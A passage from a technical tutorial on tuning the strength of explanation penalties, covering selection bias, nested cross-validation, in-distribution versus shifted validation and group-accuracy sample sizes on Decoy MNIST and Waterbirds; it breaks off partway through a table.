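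The external error was lower on all thirteen datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer dataset, where the external version gave 26.3% and the internal one 27.5%. When Cawley and Talbot tested three different classifiers on that dataset without the bias, the error rates differed by at most 0.22 points. A researcher who tuned one of the three externally and the others internally could have reported it as the best only because of how it was tuned.

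A biased tuning procedure can favor some methods over others even when researchers apply it to all of them. Cawley and Talbot examined a procedure in which researchers tune on the first five of a hundred random splits, then use the median of the five tuned values for all hundred. On a heart-disease dataset, this lowered the error by 1.01 points for kernel ridge regression but only 0.27 for a Gaussian process classifier. The bias differed significantly between the two on five of the thirteen datasets, always favoring kernel ridge regression. Two explanation penalties tuned on the same test set may likewise gain different amounts, especially if the results of one vary more from run to run.

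Noisy selection can produce a worse model as well as a misleading score. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of their classifier, with one width setting for all input features, to a flexible version with a separate width for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On the heart-disease data, which have 13 features, it had the better selection score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Searching over λ alone carries much less of this risk than searching over λ, weight decay, learning rate and training time together.

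### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the optimism by keeping the data that choose λ apart from the data that measure the result, while still using every example for both purposes at different times. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the method is older than its name, since the statistician Stone had already described it as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". With five outer folds, five inner folds and twenty values of λ, it works as follows:

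1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set the first one aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds.
3. For each λ, train five networks, each on four of the inner folds, and score each network on the inner fold it did not see. Average the five scores and pick a λ by the selection rule.
4. Train a new network at that λ on all the data outside the first outer fold, and score it on that fold.
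5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five outer scores.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including the search for λ, rather than how well any one λ performs, because each outer fold may select a different value. If the five choices are 0.1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, the search is fairly stable. If they range from 0.01 to 10,000, either the selection score is mostly noise or λ hardly matters, and the developer can tell which from the inner scores. To get a network for use, the developer reruns the inner search on all the data and trains with the λ it selects.

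The search in step 3 takes 100 training runs and step 4 takes one, so five outer folds take 505 runs. The final search and training add 101, for a total of 606. Ordinary cross-validation would take only the last 101. CDEP takes 17.1 seconds per pass through Decoy MNIST. Assuming ten passes per network and allowing for the smaller training sets inside the folds, the full procedure would take about 19 hours and the ordinary one about 4. Averaging thirty runs at every step would multiply both times by thirty. A developer with a large separate test set can skip the outer folds, choose λ by cross-validation on the training data, and use the test set once.

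In Varma and Simon's simulations, nesting removed nearly all of the optimism. On the data with nothing to learn, the nested estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. On data in which ten genes differed between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute the slight pessimism of both estimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but less training data cannot raise the error above 50% when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause in that case is that removing one sample from two classes of 20 leaves that sample's class in the minority, which biases the classifier towards the other class.

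The procedure works only if the held-out data are separate. Varma and Simon stress that every step that learns from the data has to happen inside the loop. For an explanation penalty, these steps include deciding when to stop training, as well as tuning any program that marks the irrelevant features, such as the colour rule that found the patches in the skin photographs.

All the images of one patient must also stay in one fold, in both the inner and outer splits. A network trained on one photograph of a lesion and scored on another photograph of it can succeed by recognising the lesion. The same rule applies to images made from a common source, such as one handwritten digit with several swatch shades or one bird pasted onto several backgrounds.

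Having several images from the same patient can also make σ larger than the formula gives. Suppose the group of 642 images came from 107 patients with six images each, and a network was either right on all six of a patient's images or wrong on all six. The group would contain only 107 independent results. At 85% accuracy, σ would be 3.5 points instead of 1.4, and the optimism for twenty settings would rise from 2.6 points to 6.4.

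Nested cross-validation does not remove the swatches from the data. If the swatch shade matches the digit in every fold, the outer score is an almost unbiased estimate of how well the network does on images where the shade still predicts the digit.

### When nesting is unnecessary

A developer who only wants a good classifier may not need nested cross-validation. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compares it with "flat" cross-validation, in which a single round both tunes each algorithm and produces the score used to choose between algorithms. The flat score is too high, but this doesn't harm the choice if every algorithm's score is inflated by a similar amount.

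Wainer and Cawley used 115 real datasets with two classes each. They split each dataset in half six times, each time applying both procedures to one half and testing the selected classifiers on the other. When choosing between the three algorithms that do best on average, the two procedures agreed 71% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With all twelve algorithms, they agreed 62% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. When they disagreed, the two selected classifiers usually had similar accuracy. The average difference was smaller than the typical gap between a classifier's estimated accuracy and its accuracy on the other half of the data. Wainer and Cawley treated differences smaller than this gap as having no practical importance.

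*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict chemicals' properties from their structure, similarly notes that selection bias may be absent or negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. A search over six values of λ, with many runs averaged at each, is close to that case.

Wainer and Cawley limit their advice in two ways that matter for explanation penalties. They tested algorithms with one to three settings, and they are less confident about comparisons where the number of settings differs greatly, including those with deep networks. They also exclude from their advice scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. In their data, flat cross-validation ranked gradient boosting first of the twelve algorithms, while nested cross-validation ranked it third. They suggest that gradient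 boosting may have ranked higher under flat cross-validation because it had one more setting than its two closest rivals. A network with an explanation penalty also has one more setting than the same network without it.

A hospital choosing λ for its own use can therefore rely on ordinary cross-validation, as long as nobody reports the best cross-validation score as the expected accuracy. Researchers who claim that the penalty improves accuracy need either nested cross-validation or a test set that wasn't used to choose λ.

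### Evidence that repeated test-set use did little harm

If choosing on the test set were as harmful as these warnings suggest, the most heavily used benchmarks should have become unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade, often tuning directly on the test images. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original collection process as closely as possible, and ran published models on them.

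Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

L_S is a model's error on the old test set, and L_D is its true error on images of the old kind. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test set. The adaptivity term includes the optimism that comes from choosing on the test set. Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, at about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images.

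Separating the other two terms required comparing many models. Later models had had more opportunity for tuning on the old test set, so adaptivity should have shrunk their advantage over earlier models on the new images, but the advantage grew. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

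The new images were harder. Average accuracy was 12 points lower on the main version of the new test set than on the original. When the team instead chose the ImageNet photographs that human annotators had most consistently matched to their labels, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on the test set might have inflated all models' scores by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect. Small leads were also unreliable. The first-place ImageNet model had led the fourth-place model by 0.4 points, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

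In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. In most competitions the division is random, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are a sign of tuning to the public part.

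The competitions showed little sign that choosing on the test set had inflated the results. The most popular one scored by accuracy had more than 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores still agreed closely. Among the top tenth of submissions, the two scores usually differed by less than one point.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites a similar check on MNIST by Yadav and Bottou, who released a new test set and observed no overfitting to the old one.

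*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reported more mixed results from testing language models on new problems in the style of GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics questions. Some models lost up to 8 points of accuracy on the new problems, while the most advanced ones lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that benchmark questions had entered their training data. Training on benchmark questions is a different fault from choosing a setting by its test score, so the 8 points are not an estimate of selection optimism.

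### Why small groups and shifted tests are different

These reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues found exceptions among the accuracy competitions, including three where the public or private part of the test set had 90, 100 or 209 examples, and one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against tuning to the test set.

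Worst-group accuracy often depends on far fewer images than overall accuracy does. With twenty equally good settings at 85% accuracy, keeping the inflation below half a percentage point would take about 18,000 independent images in the worst group alone. Taking the lowest of several group scores lowers the result, which offsets some of the inflation when the groups are about equally difficult, but not when one group is clearly the hardest, as waterbirds on land can be.

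Similarity between models may also reduce the inflation less on a shifted test set. Two networks that both rely on the digit will tend to fail on the same badly written examples. The errors of a network that still relies partly on the swatch overlap less with theirs, and a search over λ compares networks of both kinds.

The larger difference is in how much information the test set adds to the training data. In a typical Kaggle competition, the training and test examples come from the same source, so a competitor could have made much the same choice using held-out training examples. When the test set is shifted, held-out training examples may lead to a very different λ, and even a validation set with a different shift may not lead to the same choice as the test images.

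Comparing public and private scores would not reveal this. Suppose someone split the Decoy MNIST test images at random into two halves of 5,000, chose λ on one half and measured accuracy on the other. The two scores would agree closely because the swatch shades are random in both halves. The second score would be almost uninflated by the selection, but λ would still have been chosen using 5,000 images with random shades.

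## Why ordinary validation data picks too weak a penalty

Choosing λ on an in-distribution validation set keeps the test images out of the decision, and even a hospital whose x-rays all carry misleading tags can set aside some of them for validation. But the tags predict the diagnosis in those held-out x-rays too, so choosing λ this way tends to give a value at or near zero. A larger validation set doesn't help, because the low value isn't due to chance.

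### A two-feature example

The effect is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. The label y is 1 or −1, equally often, and the model sees two features:

$$x_1=y+\varepsilon_1,\quad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_1)=1 \qquad\qquad x_2=y+\varepsilon_2,\quad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_2)=0.25$$

The core feature, x₁, predicts the label wherever people use the model, while the spurious feature, x₂, predicts it only in the training data. The noise terms in the two features are normal and independent. The noise in x₂ has half the standard deviation of the noise in x₁, so x₂ predicts the label better during training.

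The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of the result. Least squares with a penalty on the spurious weight picks the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2\big]+\lambda w_2^2$$

In a linear model, penalizing w₂ is equivalent to penalizing the output's gradient with respect to x₂, because a one-unit increase in x₂ changes the output by w₂ whatever the input.

The expectation treats the training data as unlimited, which removes luck from the example. The averages it needs are E[x₁²] = 2, E[x₂²] = 1.25 and E[x₁x₂] = E[x₁y] = E[x₂y] = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

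$$2w_1+w_2=1 \qquad\qquad w_1+(1.25+\lambda)\,w_2=1$$

The first gives w₁ in terms of w₂, and substituting that into the second gives w₂:

$$w_1=\frac{1-w_2}{2} \qquad\qquad w_2=\frac{0.5}{0.75+\lambda}$$

At λ = 0 the weights are 1/6 on the core feature and 2/3 on the spurious one.

The accuracy follows from the weights. For an example with label 1, the model's output is normally distributed with mean w₁ + w₂ and variance w₁² + 0.25w₂², and the prediction is correct when the output is positive. The accuracy is therefore Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and

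$$z=\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+0.25\,w_2^2}}$$

If the spurious correlation reverses, so that x₂ = −y + ε₂, the numerator becomes w₁ − w₂. At λ = 0, z is 2.24 when the spurious feature is aligned and −1.34 when it is reversed. The table also has a column for a spurious feature that is aligned or reversed at random, like the random shades in the Decoy MNIST test set.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Accuracy, aligned (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, reversed (%) |
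|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 98.7 | 53.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.588 | 98.7 | 56.5 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 95.3 | 76.3 | 57.4 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.047 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 81.6 |
| Without limit | 0.5 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Accuracy on an in-distribution validation set corresponds to the aligned column, so selecting by it gives λ = 0, the worst choice in the other two columns. A finer search over λ would not change this, because the best predictor on aligned data weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance, which makes w₂ four times w₁. Least squares already finds that ratio at λ = 0, and every positive λ moves the weights away from it. Selecting by squared error also gives λ = 0, since the error rises from 0.17 there to 0.5 as λ grows without limit.

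Excluding zero from the search range would barely help. If the smallest value tried were 0.1, as in the CDEP search, validation would pick 0.1, and the model would be right on 14.3% of reversed examples. Noise in a small validation set could also change the choice from 0 to 0.1, because their aligned accuracies differ by only 0.08 points, but it would almost never change the choice to 10, where aligned accuracy is 12 points lower.

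The drop from 98.7% to 84.1% is a real loss. If a hospital knew that its tags would always match the diagnosis in the same way, λ = 0 would be the right choice. In-distribution validation identifies the best model for unchanged conditions, but people add an explanation penalty because they expect conditions to change.

### When the spurious feature adds no information

The penalty lowers accuracy in this example because the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Each feature is a separate noisy reading of y, so a model can predict y better from both than from either alone. If the core features already contained all the information that the inputs carry about the label, a model with unlimited data could ignore the spurious features without losing accuracy.

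Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed a case of this kind. The label is a linear function of the core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no further information about the label. In an image of a boat on blue water, for example, the boat is the core part and the water is the spurious part. To measure reliance on the water, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero for a model that does not use the background.

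They vary the strength of a ridge penalty, which is also written λ but is not an explanation penalty. Ridge is the same as weight decay here, so it shrinks core and spurious weights alike.

With no ridge penalty and more training examples than features, the average reliance on the spurious features is zero. Reliance rises as the ridge strength increases from zero, probably because ridge shrinks the weights on the core features and the model recovers part of the lost signal from the spurious features correlated with them. Reliance falls again only at much larger strengths, because all the model's outputs shrink towards zero.

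The in-distribution loss also improves at first, since a little ridge makes the weights less sensitive to noise in the training labels. Bombari and Mondelli prove that at the ridge strength with the lowest in-distribution loss, reliance on the spurious features is positive and still increases as the ridge gets stronger. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, uncorrelated core features of equal variance, and enough training examples for the number of features. In their experiments, reliance kept growing up to a ridge strength of about 1 on synthetic data and about 10 on a two-digit version of coloured MNIST.

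So choosing a ridge strength by in-distribution loss yields a model that uses the background. In their linear model without ridge, however, the same rule would favour a strong explanation penalty rather than none, because the penalty removes useless weights. With 400 core features, 400 spurious features, 2,000 training examples and label noise of variance σ², their formula gives an in-distribution loss of σ²/(1 − 800/2000), or 1.67σ². An explanation penalty strong enough to remove the spurious features would leave 400 weights to estimate and reduce the loss to σ²/(1 − 400/2000), or 1.25σ².

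Neural networks may rely on spurious features even with almost no ridge. Bombari and Mondelli found this when they trained a two-layer network on coloured MNIST and on photographs of boats and trucks. They explain it with a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. If that network is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with some ridge, even when its own ridge strength is zero. They also found that, at a fixed ridge strength, spurious features that were easier to learn led to more reliance on them and lower in-distribution loss. A network can thus gain in-distribution accuracy from a background that a perfectly estimated linear model would ignore, and an explanation penalty would remove that gain.

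This helps to explain why the damage differs between datasets. On Decoy MNIST, the small network got 4% of plain test digits wrong, so the swatch could help it classify digits it would otherwise miss. On the skin photographs, ordinary validation data might have favoured a positive λ, but that choice would have reflected how well the penalty worked as ordinary regularization. A λ that works well for regularization may be too weak to stop a network from using the patches.

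### Evidence that in-distribution accuracy is a good guide

The two-feature table would surprise many machine-learning researchers, because in large experiments the models with the best in-distribution accuracy have often been the best on shifted data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. They converted both accuracies to z values like those above, and on many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line.

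The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data and shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
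| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The pattern also held when Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, regularization or training time. On one of the new CIFAR-10 test sets, the models they varied this way stayed close to the line, with an R² of 0.99. Someone tuning weight decay for that shift could safely use in-distribution validation data.

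The pattern did not hold under other shifts. With Gaussian noise added to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The relation was weakest on Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images whose shifted data come from a hospital absent from the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

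Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of when to expect the line, but its assumptions exclude the two-feature example. In their model, each class is a cloud of points in many dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the move affects all linear classifiers about equally. Reversing a spurious correlation instead moves the centres along the feature that an unpenalised model weights most heavily, so models that differ in that weight perform very differently.

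### Evidence that it can mislead

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the idea more widely, with 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets and over 31,000 networks. They plotted accuracy on the shifted data against in-distribution accuracy and found a clear rising line on only some pairs. On others, the two accuracies were unrelated, every network failed on the shifted data, or networks with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy differed greatly there. But they never saw a falling line, and concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy was still a good strategy.

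Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) replied in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such studies had missed the falling lines because of the models they sampled. They took ten networks that the creators of the Camelyon17 benchmark had trained from different random starts, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among classifiers built on the same network, longer training tended to raise accuracy on the familiar hospitals slightly and lower it on the new one. The trend was much clearer among another 24,000 classifiers trained with an extra loss term that pushed them to rely on different features from one another.

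They then showed that the falling trend disappeared when they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The models instead formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different shifted accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for some datasets.

Teney and colleagues found that in-distribution and shifted accuracy were inversely related to some extent on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds and on a set of research abstracts from different years, stopping training at the best in-distribution score sacrificed performance on shifted data. On hospital records used to predict readmission, the two accuracies mostly rose together, and choosing by shifted data would have helped only marginally. On online comments, there was hardly any trade-off when they trained only a final layer and a more pronounced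 one when they trained the whole network.

They also give a small theoretical model in which the spurious features are the label plus noise, as in the two-feature example. Adding one such feature to a linear regression lowers the in-distribution loss but raises the shifted loss if the feature's noise changes enough. They do not claim to know how common this is in practice. Their evidence is enough to reject the advice to always trust in-distribution accuracy, but it doesn't show that falling lines are the normal case.

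*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that label noise can also produce a falling line. In its coloured-MNIST experiments, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, and moved in opposite directions when many were. Even with noisy labels, the two still rose together if training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong ones. A developer with unreliable labels therefore has another reason to distrust the validation score.

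### Do the benchmarks contain the problem?

If spurious features make the line fall, benchmarks with a rising line may not contain a harmful spurious feature. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading shifted datasets they audited still had the rising line, so they call these datasets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

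Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest images that had learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The tube would predict the diagnosis in held-out images from the same collection, but a newly arrived patient with a collapsed lung has no tube yet.

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on some subsets of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets and found them in widely used benchmarks. Some contained more than half of the shifted test set. A search for such subsets will turn up some by chance, so the subsets alone do not prove that spurious features caused the failures.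 But the images in them also had recognisable content in common, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The dispute has limited bearing on the choice of λ. The rising lines come mainly from comparing models that differ in architecture, size or training time, and those differences need not change how much a model relies on one particular feature. An explanation penalty is meant to change that reliance, so the models in a λ search differ in how much they use the feature that the expected shift will affect. In the two-feature example, z falls from 2.24 to 1 on aligned data and rises from −1.34 to 1 on reversed data. A high R² across architectures is therefore no evidence that the same relation holds across values of λ.

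A developer therefore also should not discard every λ whose in-distribution accuracy is below the maximum before looking for the most robust one. In the two-feature example, keeping only models within five points of the best in-distribution accuracy would leave λ = 1, which has 57.4% accuracy on reversed data, and eliminate λ = 10, which has 81.6%.

Data with a different shift may be a better guide. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted accuracy on a new shifted dataset better than in-distribution accuracy did.

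## Splitting the data when some examples break the spurious correlation

A developer who has examples that break the spurious correlation can set some aside as a shifted validation set and score every λ on them. The examples may come from a second hospital that doesn't use the misleading tags, from rare cases in the developer's own records, or from images the developer has edited.

### The procedure in order

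1. Divide the data by independent unit, such as the patient or the original photograph, before adding any artificial decoy.
2. Form a training set, an in-distribution validation set, a shifted validation set and a test set. Lock the test set away.
3. Write down the values of λ to try, the score that will decide between them, and a rule for ties.
4. Train several networks at each λ on the training set, average their scores on the shifted validation set, and choose a λ by the written rule.
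5. Train new networks at that λ with new random seeds.
6. Score the new networks on the test set once, and report the average.

Splitting the data before adding decoys prevents two versions of one image from landing in different sets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this fault in Rotated MNIST, which contains digits rotated by different angles. The usual version reuses the same 1,000 digits at every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, and they divided all the MNIST digits among the angles instead.

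The in-distribution validation set helps to explain the scores, though it isn't used to choose λ. If a network does well on it and badly on the shifted set, the network still relies on the spurious feature, so λ is probably too small. If it does badly on both, it has probably lost the ability to classify at all, so λ is too large. The in-distribution score also shows how much the penalty reduces accuracy if conditions stay the same.

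Stopping training at the best in-distribution score can select a network that relies on the spurious feature, as Teney and colleagues found on Waterbirds. The simplest solution is to train for the same number of passes at every λ.

Step 5 keeps a lucky random seed from inflating the final score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Change is Hard*, which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data, and then trained again with three different seeds.

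### Decoy MNIST with counts

The 60,000 MNIST training images can supply the first three sets, and the 10,000 test images the fourth:

| Set | Images | Swatch shade | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 48,000 | 255 − 25y | Fit the networks |
| In-distribution validation | 6,000 | 255 − 25y | Measure the cost of the penalty, break ties |
| Shifted validation | 6,000 | Random | Choose λ |
| Test | 10,000 | Random | Measure the final networks once |

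The developer splits the plain digits into sets before adding the swatches. To choose a random shade, the developer draws a number r from 0 to 9 without looking at the digit and uses 255 − 25r. About 600 of the 6,000 shifted images will get the shade that matches their digit by chance. Ideally, all the digits by one writer would stay in the same set, but the standard MNIST files do not identify the writers.

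*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses a similar split for a coloured version of MNIST. It sets aside 10% of the original data for validation and colours those images at random, like the test images, while the colours of the training images depend on the digit.

A reasonable grid for λ has nine values: zero and the powers of ten from 0.001 to 10,000. Training three networks at each value takes 27 runs. If the best value is at either end of the grid, the developer adds the next power of ten and repeats this until the best value lies inside. Training ten final networks at the chosen λ and ten at λ = 0 brings the total to 47 runs, if the grid needs no extension.

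Some values of λ are likely to tie. At 97% accuracy, the standard deviation of a score on 6,000 images is 0.22 points, so the averages of 96.8% at λ = 0.1 and 96.9% at λ = 1 in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* would count as equal. One possible rule is to take all the values within one standard deviation of the best and pick the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy, which tends to give a weaker penalty. A developer who fears a stronger shift than the one in the validation set might prefer the largest tied λ.

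Worst-group accuracy is a poor score for this split, because each of the 100 groups of digit and shade has only about 60 images in the shifted validation set. If a network were truly 97% accurate in every group, the lowest of the 100 measured scores would typically be about 90% by chance. Average accuracy works better, because the random shades already make the groups about equally common.

### Average, balanced or worst-group accuracy

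The choice is harder on Waterbirds, where the groups differ in size. The standard version has these counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four training counts but give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that waterbirds make up 23% of the training images. This matches a total of 56 + 1,057 waterbirds, so the 3,498 images are landbirds on land.

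Liu and colleagues also report the test accuracy of a network with standard training in each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 73.3% for landbirds on water, 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water. Different ways of combining these four numbers give very different overall scores. The last column below shows the standard deviation each score would have on the 1,199 validation images.

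| Score | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with groups weighted as in the training data | 97.3 | 0.5 |
| Average over the test images as they are | 85.9 | 0.9 |
| Balanced: plain average of the four groups | 85.4 | 1.2 |
| Worst group | 72.6 | 3.9 |

Liu and colleagues report the 97.3% as average test accuracy. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, a practice that Sagawa and colleagues introduced with the dataset. Using this weighting to choose λ defeats the purpose of a shifted validation set, because the two mismatched groups get only 5% of the weight. A developer who wants to use average accuracy has to check how the software computes it.

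Suppose a better λ raises accuracy by ten points in both mismatched groups and changes nothing in the other two. The worst-group score rises by about ten points, or 2.6 times its standard deviation. The balanced score rises by five points, but that is about 4.3 times its standard deviation, so it shows the improvement more reliably. The average with training weights rises by half a point, about one standard deviation.

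Worst-group accuracy is still the right score if the model must not do badly on any group, since balanced accuracy can rise while one group gets worse. If the groups are small, a developer can choose the penalty strength by balanced accuracy and set a minimum accuracy for the worst group in advance. If the shifted validation set has the same mix of groups as deployment, average accuracy is the simplest choice.

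### How large the smallest group has to be

The number of images needed depends on how small a difference between two values of λ the developer wants to detect. Suppose two networks classify the same n images from a group. Let D be the share of images that exactly one of them gets right, and let d be the true difference in their accuracy. The measured difference has a standard deviation of √((D − d²)/n). For d to be at least twice that, the group needs

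$$n \;\ge\; \frac{4\,(D-d^2)}{d^2}$$

If D is 10%, detecting a difference of ten points requires 36 images, five points requires 156, and two points requires 996. The 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set are enough to detect a difference of about 5.4 points. The formula leaves out variation between training runs, which the developer reduces by averaging over several networks at each λ.

A random split of the Waterbirds training data would do much worse. Only 1.2% of those images show waterbirds on land, so a validation set of 1,199 would have about 14, and a single image would change the group's accuracy by seven points. If the 56 such images in the training data are the only ones available, each one held out for validation is also lost to training. Holding out half puts 28 in the validation set, too few to detect a ten-point difference. With five-fold cross-validation, all 56 contribute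 to the score while each network still trains on about 45 of them.

Liu and colleagues tested how far they could shrink the validation set for their own method, JTT. It trains a standard network briefly, finds the training examples that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network that gives those examples extra weight. The method needs no group labels in training, but it has settings to tune. They tuned these by worst-group accuracy on ever smaller parts of the Waterbirds validation set:

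| Validation images | Waterbirds on land, approximately | Worst-group test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,199 | 133 | 86.7 |
| 240 | 27 | 84.0 |
| 120 | 13 | 86.9 |
| 60 | 7 | 76.0 |

Selection worked surprisingly well with 13 images in the smallest group, probably because the search was small and the settings differed greatly in quality, so even a rough score could reject the bad ones. It failed with about seven images. On CelebA, cutting the validation set to 993 photographs did no harm, although it probably included only about nine blond men. But there is only one result for each size, and another random subset might have led to a different choice.

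Searching over more settings requires more images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) included RR-ClArC, which is similar to the explanation penalties discussed here because it penalises the network's gradient along an internal direction that represents the spurious feature. Small changes in its settings caused drastic changes in both validation and test scores, and the researchers found selection unreliable. Two other methods had equally few minority examples but far fewer settings to tune, which made a lucky choice less likely.

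### The same shift as the test set, or a different one

The shifted validation images and the test images for Decoy MNIST both have random shades, so this is a same-shift design. It supports the claim that the penalty works under a known shift when the developer has labelled examples of it. A hospital is in this position if it plans to use its model at a second site and already has some labelled x-rays from there.

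A different-shift design supports the broader claim that the method works under conditions nobody has seen. For Decoy MNIST, the developer could keep the random shades for validation and reverse the shades at test, so that a 0 gets shade 30 and a 9 gets shade 255. A good result would show that a λ chosen under one shift also works under another. A bad result could mean either that the penalty failed or that the validation shift led to the wrong λ. Only scores at every λ could distinguish these two explanations.

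Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed how much this choice can matter. They studied domain generalization, in which a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and has to work on a new one. They compared nine training methods on seven datasets under three selection rules, which took 45,900 networks in total. Each search tried 20 random combinations of settings, and the rules differed in the data used to pick one:

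- Held-out images from the training domains, pooled together.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which leaves out each training domain in turn and averages the accuracies on the omitted domains.
- Held-out images from the test domain, which they call oracle selection.

The last rule is a same-shift design, because they used 20% of each domain to choose the settings and the other 80% to train or to measure the result. They call it an oracle, but it doesn't use the final test images to choose the settings.

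The clearest results come from a version of coloured MNIST with two classes and three domains. A rule based on colour alone is right for 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third. A rule based on the digit's shape is right for about 75% in all three. The table compares standard training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which adds a penalty when the best final classifier differs between domains. Like λ, the strength of that penalty needs tuning.

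| Data used for selection | Standard training, third domain (%) | IRM, third domain (%) | Standard training, seven datasets (%) | IRM, seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 10.0 | 10.1 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
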